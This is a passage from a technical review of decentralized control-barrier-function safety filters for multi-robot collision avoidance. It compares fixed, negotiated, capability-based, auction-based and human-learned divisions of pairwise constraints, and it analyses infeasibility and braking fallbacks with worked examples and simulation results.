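A certificate for double integrators builds in the braking distance, and its guarantee has no time horizon. But when two robots approach head-on, ORCA's smallest velocity change makes them move sideways, while the barrier constraint only makes them brake.

### What fixed shares cost

A fixed division rules out many commands that the joint constraint allows. Suppose the head-on pair is 2.75 metres apart, where the joint constraint requires 0.33 m/s² of combined braking. Robot i is already braking at 0.4 m/s² because it is approaching its target, and robot j's controller commands a constant speed. These commands satisfy the joint constraint, so a centralized filter would not change them. With equal shares, robot j must still brake at 0.17 m/s², because its local constraint does not account for robot i's braking.

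Wang and colleagues acknowledge that decentralized filters have to intervene earlier than a centralized one. To reduce this effect, they let each robot multiply γ by a factor of one or more, and they add a penalty to the QP so that the robot increases γ only when doing so avoids a larger change to its command. The safety proof still holds because h still cannot decrease when it reaches zero. In a simulation with two robots, this relaxation reduced the total intervention time from 4.5 to 2.9 seconds. It makes the local constraints less strict, but one robot still cannot use the unused part of the other's share of the collision constraint.

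Jankovic and Santillo measured the cost for teams of five. Their simulated robots, modeled as double integrators, crossed a circular enclosure between random starting points and destinations. The researchers ran each policy from the same 100 starting arrangements, using a barrier based on squared distance:

| Policy | Mean time to finish | Longest time | Runs that never finished | Runs in which a QP had no solution |
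|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 12.98 s | 22.15 s | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 17.26 s | 84.75 s | 4 | 32 |
| Predictor-corrector | 12.76 s | 23.75 s | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the constraint equally between the robots increased the mean time by a third. The actual difference is larger because the mean excludes the four runs that never finished.

The predictor-corrector policy uses neither fixed shares nor messages. Each robot solves a QP for the whole team without knowing the other robots' intended actions. It then compares the acceleration it calculated for each neighbor with the one it observes, and corrects for the difference at the next step. The results nearly match those of the centralized controller, but each robot has to measure or estimate its neighbors' accelerations. Jankovic and Santillo had earlier proved for two robots that the error in the constraint shrinks with the time step,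 but they have no general proof for larger teams.

### Recovering the joint solution by exchanging messages

Robots that can communicate do not have to fix their shares in advance. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A continuous-time violation-free multi-agent optimization algorithm*, give each robot an adjustable number y for every constraint it takes part in. For one pair that starts from equal shares, the local constraints become

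−Δp·u_i + (y_i − y_j) ≤ b_ij/2

Δp·u_j + (y_j − y_i) ≤ b_ij/2

The y terms cancel when the two constraints are added, so every choice of y is a valid division. Conversely, for every pair of commands that satisfies the joint constraint, some choice of y makes both local constraints hold. Adjusting y can therefore recover any such pair that a fixed division rules out.

To find the best division, the robots repeat four steps:

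1. Each robot sends its current y to its neighbors.
2. It solves its local QP, which also yields a number c (the Lagrange multiplier) for each constraint. This measures how much the robot's cost would fall if the constraint were slightly looser.
3. It sends c to its neighbors.
4. It changes y_i at the rate −k(c_i − c_j), where k is a positive constant.

A robot with a higher c than its neighbor therefore transfers part of its share to that neighbor. In the example at 2.75 metres, robot i already brakes more than its share requires, so its c is zero, while robot j's c is positive. Robot j transfers part of its share to i until j no longer has to brake, which is the centralized solution. When both constraints are active, the transfer stops once the two values of c are equal.

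A moving robot cannot wait for this process to finish before acting. Tan and colleagues point out that most distributed optimization algorithms satisfy shared constraints only in the limit, so the intermediate commands may be unsafe. In their method, the joint constraints hold from the start because y cancels at every step. If the robots act before the exchange has converged, their commands are safe but deviate from the nominal commands more than necessary.

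The division must also change as the robots move and b_ij changes. Tan and colleagues give a second update rule that reaches the best division in finite time if the constraints change slowly enough relative to k. They tested it on nine simulated agents changing formation. The constraints were two limits on the sums of the agents' coordinates, not collision constraints. Fixed and adjustable shares both satisfied the limits, but adjustable shares changed the nominal commands much less.

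Mestres, Nieto-Granda and Cortés (2024), in *Distributed Safe Navigation of Multi-Agent Systems using Control Barrier Function-Based Controllers*, applied the same idea to collision avoidance. They proved that the joint constraints hold however slowly the robots update their shares, and that the commands stay close to the centralized solution if the updates are fast enough and start near the best division. Three Jackal wheeled robots, with all computing done on board, used the method to drive in a triangular formation past obstacles. The controller is based on a model in which the robots set their speeds directly, so the experiment does not test the method on the braking constraints of a double integrator.

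Both proofs assume that every local QP has a solution for every value of y. This assumption fails when actuators have limits, because some values of y require a robot to brake harder than it can. Mestres and colleagues observe that the local problems are often solvable when y is close to its best value. Tan and colleagues say that the assumption restricts where their method applies, and leave ways to monitor it during operation to future work.

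The cancellation also depends on both robots using the same values of y. Tan and colleagues assume that the robots exchange them simultaneously. If robot j reduces its share before robot i receives the message to increase its own, the two shares briefly add up to less than the joint constraint requires. Fixed shares avoid this problem because the robots exchange nothing.

Communication links can also appear and disappear as robots move in and out of range, which can make the shared variables jump. In *Distributed Safety-Critical Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Communication Topologies*, Cheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) multiply each pairwise constraint by a factor that fades smoothly to zero at the edge of the communication range. They also add a constraint that keeps the whole team connected, which limits how freely the robots can move. Their method covers only a fixed set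 of robots. *Anytime Plug-and-Play Control with Contract-Based Distributed MPC* (2026) argues that barrier methods that need a connected network or full knowledge of the team's state are unsuitable when robots join and leave during operation.

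## Unequal shares: capability, auctions and human custom

Equal and proportional shares don't account for which way a robot can move or what it is trying to do, both of which change from moment to moment. Several later methods set the shares from one or both of these factors, and others infer the shares from how people drive. Researchers call the result "responsibility", but they use the word for at least three different things.

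### Three meanings of responsibility

In a certificate, a robot's responsibility is its share of the constraint, meaning the braking it must do by itself. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) instead defines responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from its preferred command. In everyday speech, the word often means blame for a past accident.

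The head-on pair shows how the three can differ. At 1.5 metres, closing at 2 m/s, equal shares require each robot to brake at its limit of 1 m/s². Robot i's target is half a metre ahead, so its own controller is already braking that hard and its filter changes nothing. Robot j's controller commands a constant speed, so its filter changes the command by 1 m/s². The shares are equal, but only robot j departs from its preferred command. If a hidden fault keeps robot j's brakes from responding, the robots come closer than the safety distance 0.6 seconds later. Robot j has failed to deliver its share, but the blame may belong to a technician who skipped an inspection, or to nobody.

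Blame depends on facts that a constraint does not contain, such as what an agent knew. *Responsibility and blame* separates responsibility, the degree to which an action caused an outcome, from blame, which depends on what the agent believed beforehand. A marksman who fires a live bullet while certain it is a blank can have a responsibility of 1 and a blame of 0.

Responsibility also depends on what the agent could have done. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) counts someone as responsible only if they had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. By that test neither robot in the example is responsible, because neither can keep the pair half a metre apart on its own, even by braking and swerving as hard as it can. Such states are normal under a certificate that relies on the brakes of both robots. *Counterfactual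 Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares two vehicles that were equally prone not to brake, and assigns more responsibility to the one that could have avoided the collision entirely.

### Shares that follow capability

Wang and colleagues' proportional shares use one acceleration limit per robot, as if it applied in every direction. But how hard a wheeled robot can accelerate away from a neighbor depends on its heading and speed. For example, a stopped car-like robot that cannot reverse cannot accelerate away from a neighbor in front of it, however strong its motor.

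Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, therefore recalculate the shares at every step. They describe each robot by the motion of a point on or slightly ahead of its body, so one pairwise constraint fits every type. They then set the shares in two stages.

The initial share depends on how easily each robot can resume its task. For each robot, σ is the size of the gap between its current velocity and its controller's intended velocity, multiplied by the largest acceleration the robot can produce in the direction of the intended velocity from the current one. Robot i's share is σ_i/(σ_i + σ_j). The idea is that a robot that can quickly recover its intended motion can take a larger detour. Oddly, a robot already moving at its intended velocity has σ = 0, so it gets no share at this stage. To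 compute its share, robot i also needs its neighbor's intended velocity, which it cannot sense, so the robots have to communicate or know each other's controllers.

The second stage clips the share to the range both robots can deliver. If the constraint requires a combined acceleration A away from each other, and robots i and j can produce at most m_i and m_j along the line between them, robot i's share must lie between 1 − m_j/A and m_i/A. For the earlier pair, with braking limits of 1.5 and 0.5 m/s² and 2 metres apart, A is 1.54 m/s², so the agile robot's share must be between 68% and 97%. If the first stage proposes 50%, clipping raises it to 68%, so the agile robot brakes at 1.04 m/s² and the slow one at its limit of 0.5 m/s². If no share satisfies both bounds, the robots together cannot meet the constraint, and the method falls back to equal shares.

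Kim and colleagues tested this with five types of simulated robot:

- double integrators, which can accelerate in any direction;
- unicycles, which can turn on the spot;
- differential-drive robots, which lose forward speed when they turn;
- car-like robots, which must be moving to turn;
- forward-only robots, which are car-like but cannot reverse.

Teams of 10, 20 or 30 robots, with equal numbers of each type, drove between random points in an 11-by-11-metre area, in 50 trials for each team size. The researchers counted how often a robot's local QP had no solution, as a percentage of all control steps. With 30 robots the rates were:

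| Robot type | Equal shares | Capability-aware | Capability-aware with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.48% | 2.29% | 1.92% |
| Forward-only | 13.47% | 8.86% | 6.62% |
| Car-like | 2.89% | 1.52% | 1.86% |
| Differential-drive | 0.42% | 0.37% | 0.48% |
| Unicycle | 0.39% | 0.43% | 0.38% |
| Double integrator | 0.21% | 0.26% | 0.23% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the two types of robot that are worst at getting out of the way. Clipping helps the forward-only robots but leaves the car-like ones slightly worse off than capability-aware shares alone. The remaining 1.92% failure rate is not negligible, because each robot solves 20 QPs per second, so about 12 fail every second across the team when all 30 are driving. Clipping handles one pair of robots at a time, so the constraints from several neighbors can still conflict.

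With the full method, 89.6% of the robots in the 30-robot teams reached their goals within the 50-second limit. Trials averaged 5.1 violations of a pairwise safety distance, with a mean depth of 1.8 centimetres. The safety theorem doesn't rule these out, because it assumes that every local QP has a solution. A filter that treated each neighbor as a worst-case moving obstacle had fewer violations, but only about 1% of its robots arrived. In a test with five small physical robots, each configured as a different type, the more agile robots made larger detours.

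Sah and Keshavan call such rules heuristic because they make each pairwise constraint achievable without checking whether a robot can meet all of its constraints at once. Their method instead chooses the shares that leave the most constrained robot as much room as possible in its local problem. When the actuator limits form a polygon, this choice is a linear program. In 320 paired simulations, the method cut the proportion of infeasible control steps from about 50% to 6.2%, and the runs with a safety violation from 118 of 160 to 24 of 160. The starting rate of 50% indicates much harder scenarios than those of Kim and colleagues, so the two sets of results cannot be used to rank the methods.

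Designers also assign unequal shares for reasons unrelated to capability. Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2022), in *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences*, derive the shares from a degree of selfishness assigned to each agent. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) sets them by rank, so that robots further down a chain do more of the avoiding and the robot under human control is freer to manoeuvre. *GJK-CBF* (2026), a method for robots with irregular shapes, lets the user choose the share.

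### Auctions and all-or-nothing assignment

A more radical option is to give each constraint to one robot and release the other from it. Autenrieb and Spiller (2025), in *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters*, let the two robots bid for the job. Each robot computes the smallest change to its nominal command that would satisfy the constraint, given an assumed command for its neighbor, and bids the square of that change:

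bid_i = (max(0, A − â_j − n_i))²

A is again the combined separating acceleration that the constraint requires, â_j is the part robot i assumes its neighbor will supply, and n_i is the part that robot i's nominal command already supplies. A robot bids infinity if the new command would exceed its actuator limits. The robot with the lower bid enforces the constraint, unless it already has its maximum number of jobs. The coverage condition requires at least one robot in every active pair to enforce the constraint. If neither robot can do so within its limits, both enforce it until one can.

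An auction can remove the waste that fixed shares cause. In the earlier example at 2.75 metres, robot i's braking already exceeded the required 0.33 m/s², but equal shares made robot j brake too. In an auction where each robot assumes that the other holds its speed, robot i bids zero and robot j bids 0.11. Robot i takes the constraint, and neither robot has to change its command, just as with a centralized filter.

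Autenrieb and Spiller simulated 3, 8 and 20 robots in a 6-by-6-metre area. They report that the robots stayed safe, but the only evidence they show is trajectory plots. They give no violation counts and no comparison with fixed shares.

The follow-up by Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation*, replaces the auction with one optimization for the whole team. A variable z_ij equals 1 if robot i enforces the constraint with robot j and 0 if it does not. The optimizer minimizes the sum of the bids of all assigned robots, subject to

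z_ij + z_ji ≥ 1 for every pair.

This is a mixed-integer linear program. Such problems can be very hard to solve, but this one is easy because no condition links one pair to another. The optimal assignment gives each constraint to the lower bidder, which is the same result as the auction without a limit on the number of jobs.

In a simulation, 100 agents all reached their goals in 7.50 seconds, compared with 22.60 seconds when every agent enforced all of its constraints. The researchers left out actuator limits in this test. Their safety theorem also assumes that every local QP has a solution under every possible assignment, which is a strong assumption when one robot may have to do all the braking for several neighbors. They cite the average value of the barrier function as evidence of safety, but an average can stay positive while one pair is too close.

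### Does the assigned robot brake enough?

Safety depends on what the enforcing robot i assumes about robot j, which the assignment has released. The joint constraint is a_i + a_j ≥ A, where a_i and a_j are the separating accelerations that the two robots supply. Robot i does not know a_j, so it assumes a value â_j and enforces a_i ≥ A − â_j. This implies the joint constraint only if â_j ≤ a_j, so robot i must not assume more separating acceleration than robot j supplies. Autenrieb and colleagues state this condition explicitly in their theorem.

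Both papers suggest two assumptions that robot i can make about its neighbor j. If the robots can communicate, robot i may assume that j mirrors its avoidance, so â_j = a_i. If they cannot, it assumes that j keeps a constant velocity, so â_j = 0.

The mirror assumption does not meet the condition in general. It turns robot i's constraint into a_i ≥ A/2, which is half the required braking, and is safe only if robot j brakes at least as hard as robot i. After the auction, robot j no longer has to do so. If the pair is 2.75 metres apart and both nominal controllers hold their speed, robot i brakes at 0.17 m/s² and robot j not at all, so half of the required 0.33 m/s² is missing. The assumption is sound when both robots enforce the constraint, because they then share the required braking equally. Since an auction needs communication, the papers' own rule leads robots to use the mirror assumption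 in exactly the case where it fails.

Assuming that the neighbor holds its velocity is safer but not always sufficient. A released robot may speed up toward robot i, either because its target lies that way or because it is avoiding a third robot. The assumption also breaks the fallback in which both robots enforce the constraint. At 2 metres, where A is 1.54 m/s² and each robot can brake at no more than 1 m/s², both bids are infinite. If each robot still assumes that the other will hold its velocity, each tries to supply the whole 1.54 m/s² and neither QP has a solution, although braking at 0.77 m/s² each would be enough.

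One repair is to still forbid the released robot from accelerating toward its neighbor. The assumption â_j = 0 then always meets the condition. This is the previous section's fixed division with shares of 100% and 0%. The robot with the 0% share is still restricted, whereas the auction removes its restriction altogether.

### Shares inferred from human driving

People avoid collisions all day without auctions or agreed formulas, and some researchers try to recover the division they use from recordings. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung model a group of drivers as if a single filter corrected all their commands at once. For two agents it chooses u_1 and u_2 to

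minimize w_1‖u_1 − û_1‖² + w_2‖u_2 − û_2‖²

subject to the joint barrier constraint, where û_1 and û_2 are the commands the agents would prefer and the weights add up to 1. (The full version adds two penalty terms that keep the problem solvable.) A large weight makes it costly for an agent to depart from its preferred command, so a larger weight means less responsibility.

Their simplest example has two agents on a line that command their velocities directly and must stay at least 1 metre apart, with h = (x_1 − x_2)² − 1. Suppose they are 2 metres apart and each would otherwise drive toward the other at 1 m/s. The barrier condition with κ(h) = h limits their closing speed to 0.75 m/s, so together they must give up 1.25 m/s. With w_1 = 0.2, agent 1 gives up 1 m/s and stops, while agent 2 slows only to 0.75 m/s. With w_1 = 0, agent 1 gives up the whole 1.25 m/s and backs away.

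The researchers infer the weights with a neural network that outputs them for each situation. They adjust the network until the filter's commands match the recorded ones. On synthetic data, the method recovered the weights used to generate the data.

They then applied it to recordings of pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance. When a faster car came from behind and overtook, the network assigned it a much larger weight because the slower driver gave way. When both cars started side by side at the same speed, sometimes one driver went first and sometimes the other. The network averaged these two patterns and assigned equal responsibility in every situation, which hides both of them.

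Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, address this by training a model to predict a distribution over weights, using five minutes of drone recordings of one intersection. For two cars approaching the intersection, the model first predicted a distribution with two peaks, one for each order in which the cars might cross. As the later arrival drew closer, the distribution shifted toward that car giving way.

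Nobody can check such weights directly, because recordings contain no true value for responsibility. The researchers instead tested how well the weights predicted each car's position over the next second. The average error was between 0.18 and 0.22 metres for five variants of the model, compared with 0.41 metres for the preferred commands alone and 0.14 metres for a network that predicted commands without modelling responsibility. The two variants with the smallest errors gave every car the same weight in every scene. They did well because most cars in the recordings drove at constant speed. Accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned who gives way.

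The weights also depend on a guess about what each driver wanted. The 2026 model sets every driver's desired speed to 10 m/s, so a driver who slows down for a private reason can be counted as giving way. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, face the same ambiguity with constraint shares, since a driver may have braked because safety required it or out of preference. They choose the largest shares consistent with the recorded driving, which attributes as much of the behavior as possible to duty rather than preference.

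In the data from Boston streets, the car behind has more responsibility than the car in front, whereas in the lane-swapping data, the car in front gives way to the faster one behind. Both patterns can be accurate for their settings, but they imply opposite design rules for the car behind. A robot that copied the lane-swapping pattern could also gain priority by approaching faster. The weights would be the same whether slower drivers yielded out of courtesy or fear.

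Inferred shares can still make a robot less cautious. Cosner and colleagues ran a simulated car through 120 traffic scenes with three versions of the constraint, using learned shares, equal shares, or a worst-case assumption about other drivers. The car with learned shares covered 6% more distance than the worst-case version, and both had a safety violation rate of 0.83%, which corresponds to one scene. The rate with equal shares was 2.5%, or three scenes, but this difference is too small to establish that learned shares are safer.

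The same researchers used their learned shares to analyse two crashes. In one, a car turned onto a road in front of another, which kept accelerating and hit it. The turning car had the larger share of responsibility at first, but the shares then became similar, and the other car violated its constraint more severely just before the impact. The researchers judged that the turning driver had acted irresponsibly but that the other was "ultimately culpable", a reading they call subjective. Deciding whether creating the danger or failing to respond to it counts for more requires a further rule, of the kind traffic law supplies.

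A safety proof holds only if the two particular agents in an encounter supply shares that add up to the whole constraint. If a robot takes 30% of the constraint because drivers usually supply the other 70%, it has no guarantee of safety with a driver who supplies less.

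## When no safe command exists in a crowd

The safety proofs assume feasibility, which means that at least one command meets all the constraints and the actuator limits at once. When no such command exists, the QP solver returns an error instead of an acceleration, but the robot still needs a command for the next fraction of a second.

Feasibility can fail in three ways:

- Split failure: some joint command for the team meets every constraint, but once the robots have divided the constraints, at least one robot has no command that meets all of its shares.
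- Joint failure: no joint command meets every constraint, so a central computer would fail too.
- Dead end: every robot has an allowed command now, but whatever the robots do, they will reach a state where one of them has none.

The test by Sah and Keshavan distinguishes between the first two causes. It calculates how much room the joint problem leaves and how much the best possible division leaves the most constrained robot. If the joint problem has a solution but even the best division leaves some robot without one, decentralization is the cause. The test covers a single instant, so it cannot detect a dead end.

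### Three robots in a corridor

Suppose three robots are in a corridor too narrow for passing. The middle one stands still, and the other two approach it from opposite sides at 1.5 m/s, each 1.5 metres away from it. The safety distance is 0.5 metres, and every robot can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s².

Every pair is safe under the pairwise certificate. The middle robot and either neighbor are closing at 1.5 m/s and could together cancel 2 m/s in the metre they have left, so their margin h is 0.5 m/s. The outer robots are 3 metres apart and closing at 3 m/s, and they could cancel 3.16 m/s, so their margin is 0.16 m/s.

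All three margins are positive, yet a violation is unavoidable. Each outer robot needs 1.125 metres to stop and has only 1 metre. Even with full braking, it reaches the safety distance after one second, still moving at 0.5 m/s. The middle robot can make room on one side only by giving up the same amount on the other.

The pairwise margins do not account for this because they count the middle robot's full acceleration twice, once in each direction. A group can therefore be unsafe even when every pair in it is safe.

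The choice of γ determines which failure appears first:

| γ | Combined braking required of the middle robot and each neighbor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38 m/s² | Joint failure: the outer robots would each have to brake at 1.38 m/s², beyond their limits. |
| 5 | 0.88 m/s² | Split failure: the constraints hold if both outer robots brake at 0.94 m/s², but equal shares require the middle robot to accelerate at 0.44 m/s² in both directions at once. |
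| 15 | none | Dead end: every robot's QP has a solution, but the outer robots still cannot stop in time. |

The physical situation is the same in all three rows. A larger γ only delays the solver's failure. Sah and Keshavan proved more generally that tuning γ changes how much the constraints require but not how much the actuators can supply.

On an open floor, the middle robot could escape by accelerating sideways at 1 m/s² while the others braked, which would keep all three more than half a metre apart. The filter would not find this manoeuvre, because the constraints at this instant contain only accelerations along the line through the robots, so accelerating sideways does not help satisfy them.

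### How often it happens as teams grow

Sah and Keshavan measured failures in teams of 6 to 12 simulated vehicles that drove between random points in a square 5.2 metres wide. The area stayed the same, so larger teams were also denser. For teams of identical vehicles, the percentage of control steps at which a QP had no solution was:

| Vehicles | Equal shares | Optimized shares | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
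| 6 | 27.3% | 5.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 | 44.9% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 60.9% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| 12 | 68.6% | 7.2% | 8.0% |

With equal shares, the failure rate rises steeply with team size, while the centralized rate hardly changes. This suggests that most of the failures come from how the shares are divided rather than from a lack of braking power. The optimized shares fail slightly less often than the centralized filter because the two filters steer the vehicles into different states. In identical states, the optimized shares could not do better, since any workable division is also a solution to the centralized problem.

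The percentages also don't reflect that a computer that knows the whole team's state has to calculate the optimized shares and broadcast them at every step, so only the final QPs are local. The vehicles could accelerate only along their heading, which makes conflicts more likely than for double integrators.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues simulated much larger teams of drones in *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026). When all the drones flew toward one point with equal shares, each drone had no safe command at an average of 121 control steps per flight in a team of 50, 184 in a team of 100 and 242 in a team of 150. The proportion of drones that arrived without a collision fell from 95.9% to 91.6%.

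In another scenario, the drones started on two circles, one inside the other, and the two groups flew toward each other. The average was about 140 steps at every team size. Larger teams therefore do not always have more failures, because the number of failures also depends on how many drones meet in the same place.

### Loosening the constraints

A robot whose QP has no solution can loosen its constraints. The mildest way to do this is the relaxed certificate by Wang and colleagues, which lets each robot increase γ. This cannot help at the boundary, where infeasibility is most dangerous, because γ multiplies h³, which is zero there. In the corridor, increasing γ from 1 to 15 removes the error, but the collision still happens. Wang and colleagues therefore list the relaxed certificate as guaranteeing safety but not feasibility, so the safety guarantee applies only while the QP has a solution.

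A stronger relaxation lets the solver violate the constraints but keeps the violation as small as possible. The QP then always has a solution, but the robot is no longer guaranteed to avoid collisions. Jankovic and Santillo used this method in their simulations of five robots. In the worst case with equal shares, two robots, each with a radius of 2 units, overlapped by about 0.2 units.

The researchers then reran the simulations with a larger safety distance, which prevented the overlaps but left less free space. As a result, the number of infeasible runs rose from 32 to 38 out of 100, and the mean time to finish rose from 17.3 to 19.9 seconds.

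If a robot must loosen a constraint, it matters which one. Sah and Keshavan examined 52 conflicts in teams of 6 to 16 vehicles. Dropping the constraint that their test identified as the cause restored feasibility in 94% of them. Dropping the constraint for the closest pair, an obvious choice, did so in only about 5%. On average, 1.4 pairs were responsible for a conflict, even when dozens of constraints were active. A pair has no protection while its constraint is dropped.

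### Making each robot responsible for its own speed

For double integrators without actuator limits, joint failures cannot occur. Jankovic and Santillo proved this for a barrier based on squared distance by finding a command that always works:

u_i = −λv_i for every robot i,

where λ is a positive constant set by the barrier's parameters. Every robot brakes in proportion to its own velocity, so all the relative velocities shrink together and every pairwise constraint holds. The number of robots makes no difference. With actuator limits, the same command still works if the robots drive slowly enough that λv_i never exceeds their braking limit.

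This result weakens one of Zhong and colleagues' explanations for infeasibility in large teams. They point out that the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of drones, while the number of commands grows only linearly. With seven or more drones, the joint problem has at least as many constraints as unknowns, which they argue makes contradictions more likely.

But in their model, too, all the joint constraints hold in the safe set if every drone brakes in proportion to its speed. The simulated drones could not do this, because they could brake at no more than 1 m/s² and had to keep a minimum speed. The drones therefore failed because of these limits and the equal division, not because of the number of constraints as such.

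Equal shares can rule out proportional braking even when it would work. Suppose the outer robots in the corridor approach at 1 m/s and are 1.25 metres from the middle one, with γ = 1. They need 0.5 metres to stop and have 0.75 metres available. The certificate requires each outer robot and the middle one to brake by a combined 0.76 m/s². Equal shares assign half of this to the middle robot, which would have to accelerate at 0.38 m/s² left and right at the same time. All the constraints would hold if the middle robot stood still and the others braked at 0.76 m/s².

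In *Asymmetric Design of Control Barrier Function for Multiagent Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Etchu, Origane and Kurabayashi (2023) divide the constraint so that this solution stays available. Each robot is responsible for the part of the approach that its own velocity causes. A robot at rest causes none, so its constraints only limit how hard it may accelerate toward a neighbor, and standing still always satisfies them. The two shares still add up to the joint constraint, so the safety argument does not change. To calculate its share, a robot needs its own velocity and its neighbor's relative position and velocity.

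Their proof again uses proportional braking. They show that

u_i = −m(γ + 1/T_c)v_i

satisfies all of robot i's constraints at once, where m is its mass and T_c is a time constant in the barrier function. The command does not depend on the neighbors, so it works for any number of them.

To test this, the researchers simulated 20 robots converging on one point, with 100 runs for each of three values of γ. A QP had no solution in 74, 85 and 100 of the runs with equal shares, and in none with asymmetric shares. The researchers also placed three real robots on guide rails and drove the outer two toward the middle one at 0.3 m/s. With equal shares, the robots came closer than the 40-centimetre safety distance. With asymmetric shares, they stopped in time, although noise in the laser measurements still made the middle robot's limits conflict at a few moments.

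The proof assumes unlimited braking, and the command it relies on can require extreme deceleration. In one of the paper's simulations, robots moved at 5 m/s with T_c = 0.025 seconds and γ = 2. The formula then gives a deceleration of 210 m/s², more than 20 times gravity. A gentler command may also satisfy the constraints, but the proof does not show that one exists. Asymmetric shares therefore prevent split failures, but they cannot help robots that are moving too fast to stop, like the original three in the corridor.

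### Keeping a way out

Instead of waiting until no command is left, a robot can avoid states in which its options are shrinking. Parwana, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Space Monitoring for Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, measure the size of the set of allowed commands and treat that size as another quantity to protect. For a robot with two command components, the set is a polygon and its size V is an area. The filter adds the condition

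dV/dt ≥ −κ(V),

so the area may shrink more slowly the smaller it gets. If V, or a suitable function built from it, is a valid control barrier function, the robot always has a command that meets the original constraints.

A positive V does not guarantee that a robot can remain safe, because the robot can have many allowed commands and still be in a dead end. For a simple car model with three obstacles, the researchers calculated a valid function by finding the states from which the car could remain safe. This function excluded some states where V was positive. They consider this calculation impractical in crowded, changing surroundings, where they use V without proof that it is valid.

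Calculating V also takes work. No general formula exists for the size of such a set, so the filter approximates the set with the largest circle or ellipse that fits inside it. The filter must then calculate how that shape will change as the robot moves.

The condition on V can itself conflict with the safety constraints. Parwana and colleagues prioritize safety and allow the filter to violate the condition on V, subject to a penalty. This removes the guarantee that a command always exists, so the evidence for the practical version comes from simulations.

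In one series of runs, a robot drove among walking people and forbidden zones for up to 7 seconds, with widely varying starting states and controller settings. The standard filter had no safe command left after 1.64 seconds on average. With the added condition, it reached that point after between 3.65 and 4.74 seconds, depending on how fast V could shrink, and many of the runs still became infeasible. The added condition also makes the filter change the nominal command more than immediate safety requires, because the filter chooses commands well inside the allowed set instead of on its edge.

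Zhong and colleagues use a simpler geometric rule. Each drone tries to keep all its neighbors in the same octant (one of the eight regions around it), so that a single direction leads away from all of them. This is meant to avoid the conflicting constraints that arise when a robot has neighbors on opposite sides, as in the corridor.

When a team of 150 drones flew toward one point, the rule reduced the average number of infeasible steps per drone from 242 to 194. In the scenario with two circles, it cut the number by about half, and every drone arrived without a collision. This rule is also a preference that the filter may violate, since a drone in the middle of a crowd cannot always have all the others on one side.

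General proofs that several constraints will remain compatible are rare. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that using several barrier functions together has worked well in practice despite relatively little theory. The direct results it cites cover special cases, such as linear systems and unicycles avoiding circular obstacles.

### Braking to a stop

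In 2017, Wang and colleagues proposed a more cautious "feasible" certificate, based on the idea that once all the robots have stopped, they can stay where they are. It ensures that two robots can stop completely, not just cancel their closing speed, without coming too close.

A robot's stopping path, which is v²/(2α) metres long, fits inside a circle centred on the path's midpoint, with radius v²/(4α). If the two robots' circles are at least D_s apart, the robots can brake at the same time without violating the safety distance. The barrier function is

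ĥ_ij = M² − (D_s + v_i²/(4α_i) + v_j²/(4α_j))²,

where M is the distance between the midpoints. This condition excludes the dangerous state in the corridor. At a distance of 1.5 metres from the standing robot, it allows an approach speed of at most 1.41 m/s, compared with 2 m/s under the original certificate.

Each robot then follows three rules:

1. If its QP has a solution, it carries out that command.
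2. If the QP has no solution and the robot is moving, it brakes as hard as it can.
3. If the QP has no solution and the robot has stopped, it stands still until a solution exists again.

The feasible certificate is more cautious, so it keeps robots farther apart and intervenes for longer. It requires two robots driving one behind the other at 1.5 m/s to stay 1.63 metres apart, even though they are not getting any closer. The original certificate allows any gap above 0.5 metres. In Wang and colleagues' two-robot simulation comparing their certificates, the filter intervened for 5.4 seconds with the feasible certificate, 4.5 with the original and 2.9 with the relaxed one.

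Wang and colleagues state that a robot following these rules always remains safe. Their proof relies on a lemma in which both robots start braking at the same time, but a robot enters braking mode only when its own QP has no solution. Its neighbor's QP may still have one, in which case the neighbor keeps driving on the assumption that the first robot will do its share of the avoidance.

Jankovic and Santillo demonstrated the problem in a simulation of three robots, with two passing a stationary third from opposite directions. The stationary robot's QP had no solution, and braking had no effect because the robot was already stopped. The other two robots' QPs still had solutions, so they kept moving and hit it. This simulation used a barrier based on distance, not the stopping barrier.

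The published formulas for the stopping barrier have the same gap, even with only two robots. If one robot stands still and another approaches at 1.41 m/s from 1.5 metres away, the moving robot is at the boundary, where only full braking at 1 m/s² will stop it in time. But its share of the constraint requires only 0.25 m/s². The standing robot is assigned the rest, which it cannot supply because its acceleration drops out of the formula at zero speed. Its QP fails and it stays where it is, while the moving robot may brake too gently to stop outside the safety distance.

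One repair is to have every robot check its neighbors' QPs as well as its own and brake if any has no solution. Jankovic and Santillo point out that a robot can do this without knowing its neighbors' nominal commands, because those commands don't affect whether a QP has a solution. This repair requires more computation and a rule for when to start again. If the robots resume as soon as every QP has a solution, their motion may be jerky, and if they wait until everyone has stopped, they lose time. Another repair is to divide the constraint according to each robot's own speed, as Etchu and colleagues do. If one robot is stopped, this would assign all the braking to the moving one. Neither repair protects a stopped robot from a neighbor that does not follow the rules.

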